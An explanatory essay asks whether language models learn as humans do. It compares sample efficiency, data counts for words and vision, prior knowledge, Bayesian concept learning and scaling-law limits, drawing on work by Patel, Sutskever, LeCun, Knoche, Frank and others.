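# Do AI systems learn as humans do? Sample efficiency, transfer and the role of prior knowledge

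## How people and language models learn, and where the dispute lies

Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People learn words, rules and skills from much less. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of performance. They disagree about how large the difference in sample efficiency between people and models is, and about whether it comes from a different way of learning or mostly from a different starting point.

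A person who is told once that "X is bigger than Jupiter" can later work out that Jupiter is smaller than X and that X is bigger than the Earth. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) uses this example to describe what we ordinarily expect of human learning. A language model may need dozens of training passes over such statements before it reproduces them reliably, and may still fail to reverse them. But if the statement is in its prompt, the model can usually reverse it at once. The same model can therefore look like a slow learner or a quick one, depending on whether it gets the information through training or in the prompt, and this difference results from how these networks work.

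### How a network learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and they are random before training. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which proposes better starting points, contrasts this "blank slate" with biological learners, which do not begin from one.

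Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The largest planet is Jupiter". The network receives the first four words and gives "Jupiter" a probability of, say, 0.05. The error on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

error = −log p(correct token)

At a probability of 0.05 the error is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 it would be about 0.7, and at 1 it would be zero. An algorithm named backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

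new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The cycle then repeats with the next stretch of text, many millions of times. Each step has to be small because the model uses the same weights for every other sentence in the data, and a big change that corrected the prediction of "Jupiter" could make thousands of other predictions worse. This is one reason a model tends to learn little from seeing a fact once. The effect of a step also depends on word order, so making "Jupiter" more likely after "The largest planet is" does not necessarily make "the largest planet" more likely after "Jupiter is".

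Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that its main strengths are the enormous amount of data and not having to think hard about which data to include. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. It can work with relatively few examples, though good generalization often takes hundreds to thousands, as Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

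In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training adjusts it toward those that earned reward. In the simple version that Sutskever described to Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, the model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps of reasoning or action before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. On a long task, the model therefore learns nothing until it has finished. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel later described the procedure as a way of manufacturing data. Laboratories run the model until it finds solutions that pass a check, he writes, and then train it to predict those solutions much as it once predicted internet text. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding. It also takes hundreds to thousands of attempts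 per problem, whereas a student might practise the problem once or twice.

In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A user puts examples, instructions or a whole document into the prompt, and everything the network computes afterwards depends on them. The ability to adapt in this way arises during pretraining, but each adaptation lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, complained in an October 2025 interview with Patel that you can't just tell a model something and have it remember. Developers can work around this limit with software that saves notes and pastes them into later prompts.

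### What the comparison measures

To measure sample efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance and count how much data each learner needs to reach it. Han and McClelland did this with an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, presented through true-or-false statements about neighbouring pairs. People took about ten repetitions to pass 90% accuracy on the statements. Three open models took 35 repetitions when fine-tuned, and two repetitions when the statements and their answers stayed in the prompt. Han and McClelland say that the exact figures depend on the training settings, but it is hard to see which of the two model figures should count as a language model's sample efficiency.

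The count also depends on prior knowledge, meaning anything a learner brings to a task that makes some hypotheses more likely than others before the learner sees any data from the task. A child who hears the word "dog" once and applies it correctly to other dogs already divides the world into objects and animals. As the blogger thogiti (2026) writes in *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, "The label lands on structure that was already there." Prior knowledge includes both facts and tendencies to notice some patterns before others.

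Transfer means using what one has learned in one task or setting to do better in another. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's ability to solve analogies such as "body is to feet as table is to what?" emerges in childhood and appears to carry over easily to other domains, such as puzzles made of symbols. Such transfer is possible because of abstraction, which means representing the general rule behind particular cases so that it applies to cases that look different. For example, someone who has grasped that feet hold up a body can look for what holds up a table.

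Critics often say that networks only do "statistical fitting", which means adjusting a function until its outputs match the data. A function that matches the data may or may not have captured the rule that produced them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports an example from networks trained on addition. With three-digit numbers and one particular random start, two methods of computing the weight changes both brought the network to 100% accuracy on the training sums. Accuracy on new sums, whose numbers the network had not seen together, depended on the method and the random start. With one method, it jumped only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training. From another random start, the same method never fully fitted the training sums and stayed at chance on new ones. With nine-digit numbers, both methods reached near-perfect accuracy on new sums without that delay.

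Statistical fitting sometimes finds the rule and sometimes doesn't, and a model can score perfectly on the training data in either case. We therefore can't infer much about what a model has learned just from knowing that it learns by statistical fitting.

### Matching the timescales

Human learning runs on at least three timescales. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, a person gains experience over a lifetime, and learning a single task may take minutes. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), a study of simulated evolution, places lifetime experience in a separate loop between evolution and the task, and links it to what we call common sense. Language models learn during pretraining, during later rounds of training, and from the prompt. Every proposed match between these stages and the human timescales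 is flawed in some way.

Some writers compare pretraining to evolution. This makes language models look more sample-efficient, because the trillions of training tokens then count as evolutionary history and only the prompt counts as experience. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) develops a version of this comparison, in which learning in the weights corresponds to evolution and in-context learning corresponds to an organism's adjustment within its lifetime. The analogy has some predictive value, because a principle from biology, that the predictability of the environment decides which strategy wins, also predicted which kind of learning the networks came to use.

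Patel objects that the human genome is too small for evolution to have handed down anything like a set of trained weights. The genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks it is closer to the truth to say that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good measures of error for the brain to learn from, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime. For example, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) points out that people are not born knowing English or any other particular language. A pretrained model, by contrast, starts its next task with that knowledge.

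The storage argument seems to rule out that people inherit knowledge in bulk, but we can infer much less from it about how valuable a small amount of inherited knowledge might be. Sutskever, who doubts that pretraining has any human analog, still allows that evolution may have given us "a small amount of the most useful information possible", especially for vision and movement.

Comparing pretraining with childhood makes the models look very inefficient, since a child learns from a tiny fraction of the text. Sutskever says that by age fifteen a person knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would not make the mistakes that models make. But the experiences differ in kind as well as in amount. People learn by interacting, with a body and with help from other people, whereas models mostly learn by predicting the next token of a fixed text. *On the use of foundation models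 in cognitive science* (2026) discusses this mismatch as a problem for anyone who wants to use such models to study the mind. A ratio of word counts cannot separate the effect of the kind of experience from the effect of its amount.

One could instead compare how an educated adult and a pretrained model each learn a new skill. Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, treats a learner driver's thirty hours of practice as fine-tuning and the roughly twenty years of life before it as pretraining. Patel thinks the gap remains even in this comparison, because an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill.

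But that reply assumes that the adult's learning corresponds to further training. It might correspond better to reading a manual in the prompt, which models learn from quickly. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes research that favours this second comparison. An AI system could identify new combinations of colours and animals only after practice on 12,000 similar tasks, and the researchers think that people, too, learn quickly in context only after much slow learning. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick compares this to learning board games, where the first takes a while to figure out but by the hundredth you pick up the rules quickly.

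This match does not extend to persistence. Someone who learns a hundredth board game can still play it next month and is a little better prepared for the next one, but what a model learns from a prompt doesn't change its weights. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that better note-taking would not fix this, and that no system of scratchpads could give a 15-year-old what twenty years of work in a field would. Byrnes also predicts that a model with fixed weights, given a textbook for an entirely new science in its prompt, could not understand, criticize or extend that science. This is an opinion, not tested by experiment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, is unconvinced by a similar claim of Patel's and cites an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that in theory everything could go into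 the prompt.

Even the boundaries between the machine timescales are partly a convention. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats pretraining as in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) calls the boundaries "somewhat arbitrary", though where designers draw them affects what a model learns. A claim that people are a thousand or a million times more sample-efficient than machines therefore means little unless it specifies which human and machine processes it compares.

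### The main positions

Sutskever and Byrnes think that current systems lack some principle of learning that people have. Sutskever's evidence is that people learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution has not had time to prepare us for either. Sutskever claims to have ideas about the missing principle but declines to disclose them, so others cannot assess them. Byrnes puts the human brain in the broad class of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds a model of the world, uses it to choose actions and keeps making lasting revisions to it.

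In the 2026 post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unequal starting points, because the usual comparisons are between people with years of experience and evolved tendencies and networks that begin with random weights. Knoche agrees that a few ideas are still missing but does not expect them to look exotic. Experiments could test at least part of the disagreement with Sutskever and Byrnes by giving people and networks comparable knowledge at the start and measuring how much of the gap remains.

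Patel believes the gap is large but considers the possibility that it matters little economically. Companies can add common office tasks to the training data one by one and spread the cost of training over billions of uses. Patel is less sure about jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the data.

Some philosophers of education reject the word "learning" for machines because they think real learning requires understanding and acquiring knowledge. *Why machine learning is a misnomer* makes a related argument based on theories of human learning and agency. Kodelja (2019) concludes in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* that the answer depends on how learning is defined, and notes that the strictest definitions would mean animals do not learn either, which almost nobody believes.

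## How much data each learner receives

The usual comparison is between all the language a person has encountered by adulthood and all the text a model is trained on in pretraining. It leaves out evolution for humans and the prompt for models. Even with these exclusions, published estimates of how much more language the model receives range from about a thousand times to about a million times, and by some counts that include sensory input, a child receives more data than a model.

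### Words

Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, with 16 waking hours a day, this gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words,

close to Patel's own total of 200 million. Patel puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. That holds if the model read 200 trillion tokens. With 10 trillion the ratio is only 50,000, so the claim needs a number from the upper part of Patel's range, where the companies mostly keep their figures secret.

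The published figures are lower. Knoche lists about 15 trillion tokens for the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which are also open. Dividing these by 200 million words gives ratios between 75,000 and 200,000. Patel also treats words and tokens as equivalent. Since a token is about three quarters of a word, 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, and the ratios fall to between 56,000 and 150,000. For models with a known amount of training data, 100,000 is a reasonable round figure for this ratio.

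The estimate for humans is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts the speech around a child at between about 100,000 words a month and a soft upper bound of about a million, which is almost exactly Patel's rate. By age 20, a person at the low end has heard some 30 million words, while someone at the high end who also reads two or three books a week may have reached 400 million. Knoche cites measurements by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) for children aged 2 to 48 months, which come to a few million adult words a year, compared with the almost 12 million that Patel's rate implies. So a typical child may hear only tens of millions of words by age 12, and Patel's rate looks high for speech alone.

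Frank concluded in 2023 that models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults. The main models in that comparison, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, had trained on about 0.5 trillion and 1 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion, which is 40 to 80 times as many. The gap in word counts has therefore grown more than tenfold, but this doesn't mean that models have become worse learners, since developers added data because it made the models better. The ratio of total words also doesn't measure relative sample efficiency, because a model trained on 40 trillion tokens presumably reached many interesting levels of performance long before its training ended.

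### The senses

People also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) tries to count the visual part of this input. LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks that text alone won't lead to human-level AI, took the case of a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. About two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes (80 bits) a second:

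57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1,150 terabytes

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, receives 20 terabytes of data. By this count, the child has seen more than 50 times as much, and passes the model's total after 300 hours awake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun inferred from these figures that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

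Ten bytes a second per fibre is probably about eight times too much. Knoche's correction rests on Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, who recorded from guinea-pig retinas while showing them films of natural scenes 60 to 100 times each. Changes in a cell's firing over the course of a film could carry information, so they measured those changes and subtracted the noise, which was the variation between repeats of the same moment. They found average rates of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The animal's roughly 100,000 fibres together carried about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send about 10 million bits a second.

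This calculation treats every fibre as independent, but neighbouring cells carry some of the same information, so the true total is probably lower. The rate per fibre seems fairly solid, since *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice. LeCun's original number is closer to an upper limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that particularly strong stimuli could raise the optic nerve's rate to about 100 bits a second per fibre, but ordinary scenes produce perhaps a tenth of that.

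LeCun has since lowered the figure too, to 1 byte a second per fibre, in slides from LeCun (2025) and the 2026 lecture *World Models*. Both sets of slides also assume a larger body of text, 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. With these changes, the child's total falls to about 110 terabytes and the model's rises to 90. LeCun still claims in both that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but the child's lead has shrunk from fifty-fold to about 20%.

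Knoche extends the count to age 12. One eye's million fibres, at 10 bits a second each, send 10 million bits a second. The second eye adds only 20% because it sees nearly the same scene, which brings the total to 12 million bits a second, or 300 terabytes over 200 million waking seconds. Knoche measures the text by its information content, which is smaller than its size on disk. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, so a token of four characters holds about 4 bits, and 40 trillion tokens hold 20 terabytes. By this estimate, the child's eyes have sent about 15 times as much information as the text contains. If we use the text's size on disk instead, the factor is about 4.

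Even the factor of 15 probably overstates how much data the child receives. It discounts the text for being predictable, but Knoche acknowledges that the visual count doesn't remove repetition, such as a child seeing the same bedroom every morning.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses by adulthood. By that estimate, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens still receives a hundred to a few thousand times as much data. Patel doesn't show the calculation, but the total works out to between a few dozen and a thousand tokens per waking second. Knoche's rate, at 4 bits a token, is equivalent to 3 million tokens per second. The two estimates agree only if Patel's tokens represent a heavily compressed description of what a person sees.

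The brain compresses vision heavily as well. According to *The restless brain*, about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, 1 million leave it through the optic nerves, and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. The table applies several of these rates to Knoche's 12-year-old and compares the results with the 20 terabytes of information in the text.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Child's total compared with the text |
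|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10 billion | 12,500 times as much |
| Optic nerves (rate from LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves (Knoche) | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerves (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | about the same |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | one eightieth |

It is hard to defend any row as the child's "real" amount of data. Some AI systems also learn from images and video, and Byrnes points out that a fair count would include the visual data of frontier models. LeCun's 2026 slides describe V-JEPA 2, a system trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old. In the same slides, LeCun says that today's robots come nowhere near a ten-year-old's ability to clear the dinner table. The amount of visual input doesn't seem to explain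 that difference, though V-JEPA 2 learned mostly by watching, while children also act.

Patel and Byrnes both raise a more basic objection to counting sensory data. They argue that its volume can't be what makes people smart, because people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, miss most of it and are generally as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. Estimates of how much input a blind child misses differ. Byrnes recalls that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, but concedes that the calculation is controversial. If that figure is right, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 3 terabytes, well below the 20 terabytes in the text. Knoche guesses that the other senses might double the visual total, in which case blindness would remove only half.

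I think the objection succeeds against arguments based on the number of bits, but it is weaker against LeCun's broader claim that we learn mostly by observing and interacting.

A blind child still handles objects, moves through rooms and finds out what happens when a cup falls off a table. These experiences may teach much of the same structure as sight does, with far fewer bits.

Patel applies the same reasoning to language, arguing that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and that this is evidently enough. Patel gives no count for them, but Frank makes a similar point about children whose exposure to speech is at the lower bound, who can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

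### What counts as a sample

A network can go over the same data many times, so its measured sample efficiency depends on whether we count only the unique data or every pass. Knoche notes that training on the same text for up to four passes can lower a model's error almost as much as training once on the same total amount of unique text. With four passes, the model is nearly four times as sample-efficient if we count unique text, but its efficiency barely changes if we count every token it processes.

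AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how widely such counts can differ. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict the actions of human players in recorded games. Knoche calculates that these 971,000 games, at about ten minutes each, amount to 18 years of play. This stage alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. A league of agents then played against one another for 44 days, and the final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

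Knoche estimates that the league generated about 13,300 years of play. The training used each stretch of play twice, so the networks processed more than 26,000 years. But twelve agents were learning at the same time, some only to expose weaknesses in the others, and the average agent's share of the 13,300 years was about 1,100. Knoche says a person can become competitive in well under a year. The machine needs far more experience than a person by any of these measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used.

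AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights, and had it play against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, using the network's estimates to choose which to explore. Training then adjusted the weights to improve the network's predictions of the game's result and the moves chosen by the search. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to reach superhuman play and played about 44 million in the full run. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000.

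If the games AlphaZero played against itself don't count as data, it needed no chess data beyond the rules. That would make it more sample-efficient than any grandmaster, since people learn from teachers, books and other people's games. Byrnes resists this way of counting. If later work showed that such a program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the other 40 million or so "in its head", Byrnes would find this interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

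People also rehearse things in their heads, but Byrnes argues that this doesn't add to their total, because someone who plays through a chess game mentally, or goes over yesterday's events, is hardly paying attention to anything else, so the replay takes the place of new input. This seems right for deliberate rehearsal. It is less clear for replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, because some of that happens during sleep, when there is little input to displace. Unconscious simulation could add a great deal of practice if it ran orders of magnitude faster than real time, but Byrnes doesn't find that plausible.

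What to count should depend on the purpose. A developer with plenty of computing power but few real trials, as in robotics, has good reason to count only the real ones. But a comparison with human learning that leaves out simulated practice omits most of what the machine did.

### What a learner takes from its input

Much of the data that reaches a learner may have no lasting effect. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour uses only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses gather about a billion. A fast typist, for example, copies two five-character words a second, at about 1 bit a character. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, a person would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

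For Knoche's 12-year-old, the same rate gives about 250 megabytes, and the text corpus holds 80,000 times as much. This comparison is unfair to the model because it compares what a child takes in with everything a model is shown, but it uses the same child and the same text as the calculation that gave the child 15 times as much data as the model.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit rate includes only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count. The rate could therefore miss what people learn just by looking around. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to lines covering about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister know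 of no convincing account of how unconscious input could contribute much more. But their example is very simple, so it is little help in estimating how much information a child needs to learn what dogs or faces look like.

Counts of input also do not reflect prior knowledge. An hour of conversation adds the same 2,000 words to Patel's total whether the listener is a newborn or a ten-year-old, but the ten-year-old can learn far more from it.

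Frank adds that researchers often test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with a lot of support, so the two aren't compared at the same level of performance either. Frank still expects fairer tests to show a gap, because human adults pass most of the tests that researchers give language models, despite having received far less language.

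## What theory says about prior knowledge, model size and data

A learner can infer a rule from few examples if it already expects some rules more than others. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used a number-guessing game to show how this works. A short computer program accepts or rejects each whole number according to a simple rule, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept.

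### The number game

Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100, as they do in the University of Edinburgh's *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9*, and the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people conclude that the program accepts powers of two, so that 32 is in and 10 is out. But "even numbers" fits all four examples too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, explains the preference:

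plausibility after the examples ∝ plausibility before × probability of those examples if the concept is right

If the examples are random draws from the concept, each even number has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up at every draw. Under "powers of two", which covers only 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the chance is 1 in 6. Every example that fits both concepts therefore makes "powers of two" gain on "even numbers" by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.3. After four examples the gain is

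(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800

A player who starts out thinking "even numbers" ten times as plausible as "powers of two" will still slightly prefer "even numbers" after one example. After two examples, the player favours "powers of two" by about 7 to 1, and after four by about 480 to 1.

The same calculation explains why people are vaguer after a single example. If they have seen only 16, the concept could be powers of two, squares, multiples of four or numbers near 20. The model averages over all of these, so it gives many numbers a moderate chance of belonging, and its judgments look as if they rest on similarity. As examples accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the weight, and the judgments look as if they follow a rule.

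The gain of 50/6 depends on the assumption that the examples were drawn from the concept itself. If someone instead picked numbers blindly from 1 to 100 and reported whether the program accepted each one, the program would accept 16, 8, 2 and 64 under either concept, so these answers could not distinguish the two. Some of the speed of human learning may therefore come from assuming that other people choose representative examples, as parents usually do when they point at dogs.

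Prior knowledge matters even more than the comparison with even numbers suggests. A concept containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 makes the four examples about 5 times as likely as "powers of two" does (the exact factor is (6/4)⁴). People ignore that concept because they found it very implausible before they saw any data. A player who had never come across powers would have to give "powers of two" zero plausibility, and more examples wouldn't change that, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

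A learner with no expectations finds every set of numbers between 1 and 100 that contains the four examples equally plausible. There are 2⁹⁶ such sets, and each of the other 96 numbers belongs to exactly half of them, so the learner has no reason to think 32 more likely than 33, however many examples it sees. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. His result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, is that all learners have the same average performance on unseen cases if the average is taken over all possible rules. According to thogiti, sample efficiency comes from good bias, that is, from prior expectations that suit the problem.

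A learner can use the same general expectations for every subject. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that favours whatever a short computer program could have produced. Its total excess error over all its predictions, measured in bits, is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the data, whatever the data are about. Running this learner exactly would take infinite computation. A very general preference for simple explanations could therefore save a lot of data but require a lot of computation.

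Practical learners cannot check every possible concept either. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) deals with this by using a language model to propose candidate concepts in ordinary English and a Bayesian calculation to weigh them against the examples. The system learns concepts from few examples, but its candidates come from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

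### What people could inherit

Human expectations have to come from evolution, earlier experience or both. People who call evolution our pretraining attribute them mostly to evolution. Patel's objection about the size of the genome is even stronger than the figure of 3 gigabytes suggests. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to store because it is one of four letters, so the total is about 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even if the whole genome were about the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

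Evolution cannot have set these connections one by one, but a small amount of inherited information can replace many examples. In the number game, each example favoured "powers of two" over "even numbers" by log₂(50/6), or about 3 bits. A learner born with a 12-bit preference for "powers of two" would therefore start where a learner without it would be after four examples. That particular preference would rarely be useful, but an innate expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight could save examples in thousands of tasks. The genome has 6 billion bits in which to encode such expectations.

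A genome can also produce information that it doesn't store because, as thogiti points out, it specifies a process of development. A seed similarly contains no tree but can grow into one in the right conditions. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help to organize the visual system. A short set of instructions thus gives the brain something like training data before it has seen anything. Patel's argument limits how much information evolution could have stored in the genome, but it sets no comparable limit on what the brain could learn through such a process.

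Another proposal is that evolution mainly supplied goals for learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that evolution's more important contribution was the brain's loss functions, the measures of error or success that drive its learning. Drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity are obvious candidates. They could take up little of the genome, because a rule like "novelty is rewarding" applies to anything an animal meets. The brain's structure, meaning which regions connect and how they learn, could also be encoded in far less space than the finished connections.

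In Patel's interview, Sutskever described a related case of a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man stayed articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects emotions contribute to the brain's value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning gets feedback only from the final grade. A model with a good value function would therefore need many fewer attempts. But Sutskever thinks a learner without a value function can do everything that a learner with one can, only more slowly, and he sees the poor generalization of current models as the deeper problem.

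Rewards alone do not explain generalization. In thogiti's example, a child touches a hot stove, and the pain marks the event as important. To be careful with irons and candles too, the child has to work out that heat was the cause. Calling curiosity, imitation and shame "rewards" can also seem to explain them when it does not. Marblestone's proposal could explain which experiences the brain learns from without explaining how it learns so much from them.

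Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of our vision. He remembers that at five, after spending most of his life in one house, he could recognize cars well enough for driving. But such inherited help cannot explain why people also learn mathematics and programming well. Sutskever infers that people are probably better at learning in general, and that a complicated prior is not the main explanation.

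I find this argument persuasive against a large inherited store of subject knowledge, but much less so against a compact, general prior. A preference for simple rules, as Solomonoff described, would help with mathematics even though evolution never selected for mathematics. People also designed their notations, textbooks and programming languages to suit human minds, so older abilities with space, quantity and language may transfer. It is also unclear how quickly people learn mathematics, since schools spend more than a decade on it. If the missing ingredient turns out to be a general preference plus the computation to use it, Sutskever could call it a learning principle and others could call it a prior while agreeing about what happens in the brain.

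### What a larger model buys

The brain may also need less data because it is bigger. Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large. One would expect the brain to be larger and the models to use more data, because an animal's lifetime limits its data, while developers have had plenty of text and pay for every extra parameter each time someone uses the model.

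A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained the model Chinchilla, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow.

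The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% larger costs as much as adding 1% more data. On a fixed budget, the best model is the one for which both changes would lower the loss equally:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is then β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to fill the whole of that amount without raising the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this allows, then

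B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants from 2022, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the unlimited model needs 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data from the 2022 paper's graphs and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. With their corrected values, α ≈ 0.348 and β ≈ 0.366, the unlimited model needs 7.1 times less data. The table adds two other cases, calculated from the same formula.

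| Change to the model | Saving in data, 2022 constants | Saving in data, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as many parameters | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Unlimited parameters | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Unlimited parameters, starting from a model trained on 100 times the optimal data for its size | 140-fold | 180-fold |

So a model the size of the brain would still need about a quarter of the data. With unlimited parameters, the formula limits the saving in data to a factor that Patel rounds to 10. He compares this with a human advantage of thousands to millions and infers that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Sutskever mentions that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the brain effectively larger than its synapse count suggests. Size still wouldn't explain the human advantage, because the formula caps the saving however large the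 brain is.

The cap is less secure than it looks because it assumes that developers split their computing optimally between model size and data. They now train smaller models for much longer because these are cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) report that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard. Extra parameters would help such a model much more, as the last row of the table shows. A 140- to 180-fold saving would reduce the roughly hundred-thousand-fold difference in word counts to several hundred-fold, so Patel's conclusion still holds, though by a much smaller margin.

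Patel adds that the saving would still be finite with different constants. It could be very large, however. If α and β were both 0.1, it would be a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their values to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A model of unlimited size trained on only as many words as a person reads would have far more parameters and far less data than any of these.

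The training runs behind the formula also started from random weights and went through their text about once. The formula has no term for prior knowledge or rereading. It would therefore not fit a person's learning even if the brain learned exactly as a network does, because a person starts with prior knowledge.

It is also doubtful that people do well at next-token prediction, which is what the formula measures. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found people consistently worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. With the 2024 constants, a model of unlimited size trained on 270 million tokens, about what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, would reach a loss of about 3.5. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, would reach about 2.0. Patel's comparison requires people to predict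 text as well as Chinchilla, and they don't. People do learn to reason and hold conversations from those 270 million tokens, but no scaling law for these abilities shows how much data a larger network would need.

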